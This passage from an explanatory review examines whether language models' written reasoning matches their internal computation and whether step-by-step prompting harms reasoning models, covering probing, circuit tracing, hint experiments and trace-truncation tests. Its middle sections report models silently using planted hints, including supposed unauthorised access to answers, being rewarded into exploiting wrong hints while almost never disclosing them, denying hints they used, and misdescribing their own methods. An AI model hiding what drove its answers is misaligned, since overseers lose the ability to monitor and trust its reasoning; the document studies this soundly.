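# Whether written reasoning reflects a model's internal computation, and whether step-by-step scaffolds harm specialised reasoning models

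## Written reasoning, hidden computation and the argument against scaffolds

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one fragment at a time, and many current models write several paragraphs, or many pages, of working before the final answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, written reasoning or the trace. The network computes the answer through arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. The chain of thought reads like a person's notes on a problem, but nothing guarantees that it describes that arithmetic.

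Some people conclude from this gap that if a model trained to reason has its own way of reaching answers inside the network, telling it to work step by step or giving it a template to fill in is pointless and possibly harmful. Understanding this argument requires a rough picture of how the network produces text.

### How a model produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information to the list from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further calculation on that list alone.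 After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from those probabilities.

One such run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The numbers inside the network during the pass are called activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each token position, so a 100-token question produces about 13 million activations, even counting only the numbers at each position after each layer. Attention lets each position draw on earlier text but not later text, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

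To get a second token, the program appends the first one to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ). Here Sₖ is the text so far, M is one forward pass followed by the draw of a token, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. M stays the same at every step, and its only input is the text. They compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person can do several sums mentally in ten seconds and write down only the result. The words on the board let the person continue the work after each reset, but they don't record everything that happened in between.

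In practice, the software saves time by storing activations from earlier positions in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. The whiteboard comparison is still a little too strict. Because the activations at earlier positions come out identical each time, later positions can use intermediate results that never appeared in the text. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which networks do this. Where the next token is easy to predict, training favours using the spare capacity for calculations that become useful some tokens later.

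Within the network, this hidden channel carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that emerges in a late layer can get back to the early layers only as a written token, which is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. This one-way flow also limits how many dependent steps a network can take without writing, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, attribute that limit to the fixed number of layers.

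### A two-step sum

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models small puzzles such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. After three worked examples in the prompt, the models wrote out a fixed series of steps: `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6`.

Suppose the model has written as far as "B =" for the second time. The next forward pass has to produce a 5. Somewhere in its layers, the network combines the 2 and the 3, perhaps by retrieving a memorised sum or perhaps by calculating it some other way. Once the program draws the 5, it becomes part of the text, and every later pass receives it as input. A few tokens later, the network copies it into "A = 1 + 5", and another pass produces the 6. The text records the equations, the two results and their order. Only the activations contain the method of each addition,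 which earlier tokens the attention blocks drew on, and how close another digit came to being chosen.

Researchers can read some of this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a piece of information from activations. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and position. Before Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), began writing its steps, the best probe recovered A only about 18% of the time and B about half the time. Both figures rose to nearly 100% during the written steps, and the rise began a few tokens before the digit appeared in the text. For this sum, then, the probes did not find a finished answer already in the activations when the model began writing, though a probe this simple can miss information the network stores in a complicated form. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025)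 reports that in isolated additions simple probes recover both the result the model goes on to write and the correct result.

### From worked examples to models that reason unasked

Asking models for written steps became popular in 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the written steps are that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tested. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with examples that gave only the answer. Wei and colleagues called the written steps a window on the model's behaviour, but said that fully characterising the computation behind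 an answer remained an open question.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were optional. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question raised a version of GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The procedure calls the model twice. The first call generates the reasoning, and the second feeds it back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the answer.

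Developers then moved step-by-step reasoning from the prompt into training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described such models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

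*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the recipe in much more detail. For a first version, R1-Zero, the developers used automatic checks to reward correct final answers and the use of tags to separate reasoning from answer. They neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning, because they hypothesised that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. The released model, R1, was also trained on several thousand examples in a more conversational style and rewarded for sticking to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

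Users of such models often never see the trace. For the o1 series, OpenAI shows a model-generated summary of it instead. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the displayed thinking of its Claude models is also a summary, which many of the models omit by default. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, however, OpenAI asks anyone hosting its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw trace unless the caller declines it. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains that the trace consists of the same kind of tokens as the answer, with special markers that let the software route it into a separate stream. A reader who has only the summary is two steps removed from the computation, because the summary may not match the trace and the trace may not match the activations.

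### Specialised models and scaffolds

People who argue against step-by-step structure usually have "specialised" models in mind, a term that covers two kinds of model, which can overlap. Developers train reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long reasoning before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning. Domain-tuned models, such as Mistral's mathematics model Mathstral-7B, have had extra training in one field.

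Labels in the literature do not follow this distinction. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, call both Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct "reasoning-specialized", although they introduce the latter as a general-purpose model. The distinction matters because reinforcement learning on final answers, as in R1-Zero, leaves a model free to depart from human ways of working, whereas training on worked solutions teaches it to imitate them. A finding about Mathstral may therefore not carry over to R1.

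A scaffold is reasoning structure that someone imposes on the model from outside. Its opposite is the free-form prompt, which contains the question and no instruction on how to reason. Scaffolds come in four kinds:

- An instruction, such as "Let's think step by step". It asks for steps and leaves their content to the model.
- Worked examples, like the eight that Wei and colleagues wrote. They convey a style and a level of detail along with the idea of writing steps.
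- A template of steps. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* the prompt requires every intermediate calculation to take the form a+b=c inside angle brackets.
- A pipeline of calls, in which a program splits the job into several requests. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers, describes a set-up where a reasoning model plans the solution and other models carry out the individual steps.

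Real systems mix these. The method of Kojima and colleagues uses an instruction inside a two-call pipeline. The boundary between scaffolds and training is also blurry. Every R1-Zero training problem used a short template that put the reasoning before the answer, so the template is normal for that model and hardly counts as an outside imposition.

### The argument

The case against scaffolds draws together claims that different people make separately. In full it runs like this:

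1. Written reasoning is not the computation that produces the answer.
2. Specialised training has given the model an efficient internal route to its answers.
3. A scaffold forces the model off that route.

So the scaffold is redundant at best, and may do harm.

Among researchers, Pushkin and colleagues come closest to stating the argument against scaffolds. Mathstral did better on GSM8K with the bare question than with human-written examples, and they suggest that for models which already produce structured solutions, outside constraints on format "may interfere with their internal problem-solving processes". They compare such prompts to the hand-crafted features of early machine learning, which helped weak systems but lost out to systems that learned their own representations from data. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this comparison, because training has tuned the model's way of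 working against thousands of problems with known answers, and people who write templates usually haven't tuned them that way. Developers give similar advice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently lower the model's performance, and OpenAI tells users of its o-series models that "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance.

The argument against scaffolds relies on the premise that written reasoning is not the computation. This is trivially true in that text is not activations, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the trace omits or misstates things that mattered to the answer. Levy and colleagues show how this could happen using the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before reaching 42 needs all of those numbers, but the printout does not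 reveal the formula, and a different program could compute two terms at a time and print only every other one. Testing the claim for language models requires experiments that independently establish what influenced an answer and compare that with the trace. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, reviews experiments in which models changed their answers because of a planted hint and often did not mention it, and concludes that the chain of thought is not a faithful account of the model's work. Kudo and colleagues, however, conclude from their experiments with sums that the written steps do reflect the computation. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to say which models and tasks it holds for.

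The second premise, that specialised training gives a model an efficient internal route to answers, is a claim about what training changed. To support it, a researcher would compare a model before and after that training and show that the trained version does more of its reasoning in its activations, for instance by reaching correct answers with fewer written steps or by having the answer ready earlier. "Internal" here refers to computation in the model's layers. OpenAI uses the word more broadly when it writes that its reasoning models "perform reasoning internally", since that reasoning includes a written chain of thought that the company keeps from users. A strategy spelled out in that hidden trace is still written reasoning, so it would not be evidence for the premise.

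A scaffold can alter the model's computation because its words become part of the input to every later forward pass. To show that it also forces the model off a better route, we would need evidence that the scaffold displaced a process that was running under the free-form prompt, and that this displacement caused the lost answers. Besides interference, Pushkin and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that examples distract the model from the problem by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style and comply with a format.

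"Redundant" also has two meanings in the conclusion. It can describe an instruction, if the model would have written equivalent reasoning unasked, or the written reasoning itself, if the model would have reached the same answer without it. The advice to drop "think step by step" requires only that the instruction be redundant, so it makes sense even if the model needs every step it writes. An efficient route through the activations would imply that the text is redundant, which is a much stronger claim. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the premises, because badly matched examples could reduce a model's accuracy even if it had no internal shortcut to lose.

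## What it means for written reasoning to reflect the computation

The argument against scaffolds starts from the premise that a model's written reasoning is not the computation that produces its answer. Researchers usually discuss this as a question of faithfulness, which is how accurately the written reasoning represents that computation. They use the term for several different properties, and written reasoning can have one of them without the others.

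### Four properties

Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question, writes a page of reasoning and answers B. The page might reflect the computation in four ways:

- Matching: the steps on the page correspond to steps that the network carried out in its activations.
- Causal dependence: changing the page would change the answer.
- Completeness: the page mentions every influence that mattered to the answer.
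- Predictive value: someone who has read the page can better predict how the model will answer when the question changes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues combine the first three into one demanding definition. They count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how these combine to guide the decision. A simplified account is enough if it gets the causes right, so it need not list every multiplication in the network. They would also like the steps to be logically sound but don't require it, because a model's real reasoning can be wrong.

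Predictive value has a measure of its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts how the first model will answer the altered version. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

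*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model.

Cases where only one of the four properties holds are easy to find or construct. An example for matching comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a representation of Texas in the model's activations on the way to the answer. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model added "Dallas is in Texas" after its original answer, that sentence would match a real internal step, but the answer would not depend on it. The sentence would also be incomplete, because the model used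 a shortcut alongside the two-step route. And it would not help a reader who already knows American geography to predict anything.

An answer can depend causally on written text even when the text is encoded in a way that would mislead a reader. Levy and colleagues describe a variant of their Catalan program that prints 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. At each step, it subtracts 10 from the earlier numbers, computes the next term and adds 10 before printing. Changing the 24 to 25 would change the final result from 42 to 44, so the answer depends on the text. But a reader who took the printed numbers at face value would get the intermediate results wrong, fail to identify the rule and predict the next number badly.

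Written reasoning can mention every influence on an answer and still misstate their roles. For example, a prompt might mention that a professor prefers answer B. The model writes that it noticed this preference, set it aside, and picked B because of the chemistry. In fact, it picked B because of the professor's preference, and would have done so without writing anything. A reader would wrongly expect the model to pick B even if the prompt didn't mention the professor.

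An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it misdescribes how the model reached them. A model might recall 7 × 8 from memory, answer 56, and then claim to have added seven eights. A child who learned multiplication from that claim could still predict the model's answer to 7 × 9 by adding seven nines.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call reasoning "post-hoc" if a model generates it after its conclusion is already fixed. They point out that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

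### The trace as stored working state

Levy and colleagues argue that people misread traces as explanations. They compare a trace to words on a whiteboard and argue that both are state, meaning stored information that a process needs to continue, rather than a log of what happened.

On this view, a model can need its trace to reach the right answer even if the trace explains that answer badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It compares the trace to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and asks whether the trace holds enough information to monitor a model in practice, which is a weaker requirement than completeness.

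The state view can't show how much a real model's text differs from its computation. Models learn from human writing, so the network may well use "B = 5" in its plain meaning. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language can serve as state and explanation at once. They state flatly that traces are not faithful explanations, basing this on experiments by others, including several described below.

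The view is also in tension with the argument against scaffolds. If the trace holds the model's working state, then the model uses the text in its computation, and the text isn't redundant just because it fails as an explanation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known case of a model misdescribing its own method comes from the same study as the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its behaviour changed as the tracing predicted.

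For the prompt "36+59=", they found two routes running in parallel within the forward pass. One estimated the sum's rough size. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other route detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and used a memorised table entry to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

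The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before and nothing that resembled carrying.

The description is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9. But the description omits the estimate of the size and includes carrying, a schoolbook step that the tracing did not find. Barez and colleagues classify the case as a failure of completeness, though the added carrying makes it a failure of matching as well. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed separately through training to produce correct continuations, and nothing forced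 the two to agree.

This case is limited as evidence about chains of thought. The model gave its account after the answer, in reply to a question, so the text could not have contributed to the 95. Barez and colleagues recount a more relevant example from the same research, in which the misleading steps came before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the tracing indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to the hinted answer.

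Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that the substitute model captures the original imperfectly. The addition case therefore shows that a capable model can describe a method it did not use, but not how often this happens. That question is better suited to experiments that don't require inspecting the activations.

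### Hints that models use and do not mention

Most such experiments test completeness, usually with a design that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which the researchers reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

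An advantage of this design is that it needs no access to the network's internals. The researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint added, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint presumably influenced those answers, so a complete trace would mention it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the design to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, fake metadata containing the answer, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

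The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. They expected the model to rely more on its reasoning trace and therefore mention hints more often. Mention rates rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, it learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, and in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar pattern with hinted problems under ordinary reinforcement learning. The model followed wrong hints more and more, but its mention rate stayed low, and rewarding only the answer gave it no incentive to disclose the hints.

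Anthropic's researchers noted that their multiple-choice questions were not hard enough to require a written trace, and this limit turns out to matter. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated, on eleven models, Emmons and colleagues' earlier comparison of two kinds of hint. When the hint gave the letter of the answer outright, models used it without disclosing it more often than chance would explain. Undisclosed use fell close to the level without any hint when models had to calculate the letter. Models seem able to leave a hint's influence out of their written reasoning mainly when using the hint takes little computation.

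The figures of 25% and 39% do not describe reasoning models in general. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. For the five types that added text to the prompt, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

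DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young offers three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The choice of standard can change the result a great deal. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same traces in several ways. One method searched for key phrases and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

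| Type of hint | Key phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata with the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. In 883 traces, the first method found an acknowledgement where the judge found at most a passing mention; the reverse happened twice. The rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first place to seventh. A trace that names the professor and then argues as if the professor were irrelevant is misleading, even if it is "complete" in a lenient sense.

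Accidental answer switches may also distort the low figures. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer moved to the hinted option in a single pair of runs. The sixth type of hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, yet it produced 186 such switches in 5,976 runs. If slight changes to a prompt can change an answer by themselves, the 650 cases for the "earlier answer" hint may include a similar number of accidental switches. In those cases there would be no influence to mention, so they would lower the mention rate, most of all for the weakest hints.

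How often models appear to acknowledge hints depends on whether researchers check the reasoning trace or the final answer, too. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A user who sees only the answer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the trace omitted the hint as well.

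### Contradictory answers without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to normal prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and filtered out pairs where the same answer to both could be right. Fifteen current models and one without instruction training answered each question ten times, writing out their steps each time.

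In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. The same reasoning gives yes for the reversed question, but the model wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

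The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. The model also had to favour yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and the correct answer to the version it got wrong had to be the one it didn't favour. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84%.

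The traces in these cases lack predictive value, because anyone who had read the argument about hemispheres would have wrongly predicted a yes to the reversed question. It is less certain that the traces also hide the true cause of the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards yes or no and then construct a justification. They concede that the wording might instead change which facts a model recalls, in which case the trace could accurately reflect reasoning from different facts. But they also found that models sometimes keep the facts fixed for one version of a question and alter them for the other, and that probes could partly detect the lean before the model began to write. They call what they measured behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary for a trace to match the internal computation but does not guarantee it.

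Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the question pairs they asked, whereas the hint experiments divide by the cases in which a hint is known to have worked, so their rates are not comparable. The figures of 0.37% and 39% for R1 therefore do not conflict. R1 rarely produces this particular kind of contradiction, even though it often fails to disclose a hint that it used.

### Omission as incompleteness

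Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and positions. Putting that computation into a single line of text means compressing and selecting, so any trace will omit some influences. Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces often omit hints. In their own hint experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the relevant traces did so, in line with earlier results.

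If omission comes from selection, they reason, then the hint should turn up in some of the traces when a model answers the same question many times. If the trace is truly unfaithful, more attempts should not help. They sampled 128 responses per question and computed a measure called faithful@k:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result estimates the chance that at least one of k such responses mentions the hint.

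Google's small Gemma-3-4b model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 when the hint was a professor's opinion, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. The curves stayed almost flat for metadata hints and for black squares marking the suggested option. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model run in its reasoning mode, improved with k for all three types of hint, most of all when the hint was a professor's opinion.

A high value at k = 16 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is compatible with traces that usually leave out the hint. If one response in ten mentions a hint, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of sixteen responses will, and a person reading a trace normally has only one. The curve must also rise whenever some responses mention the hint and others do not, whatever the reason for the omission. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might pick out lucky cases, but argue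 that luck would produce similar growth for every type of hint. However, a model that occasionally mentions professors and almost never mentions metadata would produce the curves they observed. By their own test, the flat curves also suggest real unfaithfulness for two of the three types.

They also attribute much of the omission to tight limits on length. But Anthropic found that traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, which fits poorly with this explanation. Compression also cannot explain a false denial, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while their answers showed that they had used it.

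Their second experiment is more persuasive. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace the model had written without it, then measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the prompt and inserted the trace the model had written with it. With the professor hint, the inserted traces raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor, so part of the hint's effect came through the text.

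The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, which state the answer outright, and smaller for black-square hints. In Qwen-3-32B, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, which partly counteracted the hint. The language model used to classify whether a trace mentioned a hint was inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated other tests of whether the text matters, using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

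### Nudged reasoning

A hint can influence a trace that never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Thought Branches* that this happens through the choices a model repeatedly makes while writing, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check. The hint makes the choices that favour one answer slightly more likely each time. This bias adds up, even though every sentence can look reasonable.

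They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model, using questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model give the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each they picked one trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the professor. Then they copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

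As the researchers transplanted more of the trace, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Without the hint, the model did not immediately find a flaw in the reasoning and change direction. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction in these models, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

The gradual climb is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that reached the same wrong answer by accident would probably also move the model towards that answer sentence by sentence. The drop in "Wait" is more direct evidence of the hint's effect, because it comes from comparing traces with and without a hint. This drop and the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured make nudging a plausible explanation for professor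 hints. Nudging is a less convincing explanation for metadata, where much of the influence bypassed the text.

Macar and colleagues extended the idea beyond planted hints by giving Qwen3-8B the same job applicant's CV under names typical of Black or white, male or female candidates. The names changed how often the model made certain remarks, and particular remarks reliably shifted the decision. For example, describing a candidate as too senior for the job made rejection more likely. Someone reading one such trace would see an ordinary argument about seniority and no sign of the name's effect.

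Critics of written reasoning have established that a model can leave out something that changed its answer, and that reasoning models do so often enough that a reader cannot assume a factor had no effect because the trace doesn't mention it. Their opponents have established that such a trace may still be part of what produced the answer. These findings are compatible, because a trace can influence the answer without mentioning everything else that did. Neither group has shown how closely the steps of a long trace match the steps in the activations, and the tracing of 36 + 59 covers only one short sum.

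The first premise of the argument against scaffolds is therefore true of many traces, in the sense that they are incomplete. Their incompleteness lends little support to the second premise, that training has given the model an efficient way to compute answers inside the network. A nudged model reaches the hinted answer by writing out reasoning that leads to it. If the model had an internal method that made the writing unnecessary, transplanting the text would not have changed the answer.

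## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The transplant experiments suggest that written reasoning can influence an answer. Researchers can measure this causal dependence more directly by interfering with the text a model has written and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a box holds 12 pencils, and Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. Asked how many she has left, a model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30" and answers 30. There are five common ways to interfere with this trace:

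- Truncation: stop after "3 × 12 = 36" and ask for the answer at once.
- Corruption: change the 36 to 38.
- Paraphrase: reword the first step as "three boxes of twelve make 36".
- Filler: replace the whole trace with dots.
- Insertion: add a thought the model did not write, such as "one box was empty".

### The 2023 experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues ran the first four tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences per trace.

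The effect of truncation varied widely between question sets. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, more than 60% of the model's answers with the full trace differed from its answers with no trace. On three sets of school science questions, fewer than 10% did.

In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the edited trace used 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% rather than 7.2% and chose a wrong option. The eight sets ranked in almost the same order as in the truncation test.

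Dots in place of the trace brought no gain in accuracy, and paraphrasing the trace hardly reduced accuracy. The trace's benefit therefore seemed to come from the content of the steps rather than their length or exact wording.

A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other question set except AQuA. This is possible because written reasoning can change many answers while correcting about as many as it spoils.

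Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the written steps. If so, dependence on those steps varies by model and question, and no single figure can describe "reasoning models".

Reasoning models write traces of hundreds of steps, so later researchers have tested individual steps as well as whole traces. They have also tracked the probability of an answer, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. In addition, they have compared real traces with meaningless text of the same length.

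### Supplying the trace a piece at a time

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the traces of five open-weight reasoning models into tenths. They gave each model the question and the first part of its own trace, closed the reasoning section, and measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token. This is a forced answer, meaning that the researcher starts the answer for the model and leaves no room for further reasoning.

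On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. It rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of about 12,000 questions, accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%.

Three controls of equal length show where the gain came from. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with no trace, across all models and both question sets.

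| Text supplied | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

These controls matter because removing reasoning also puts the model in an unfamiliar format. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, found that truncation exaggerated how much the decisions depended on the reasoning. Compared with neutral filler, the content of the reasoning had a modest effect. In the experiment by Ballon and colleagues, the controls had the same forced ending as the real traces but produced little or none of the gain. So reasoning models do use what they write on questions like these.

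Formatting also affected their results. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply when it received the last tenth of its trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had used a mathematical command to box the answer, which biased the forced answer towards the letter A.

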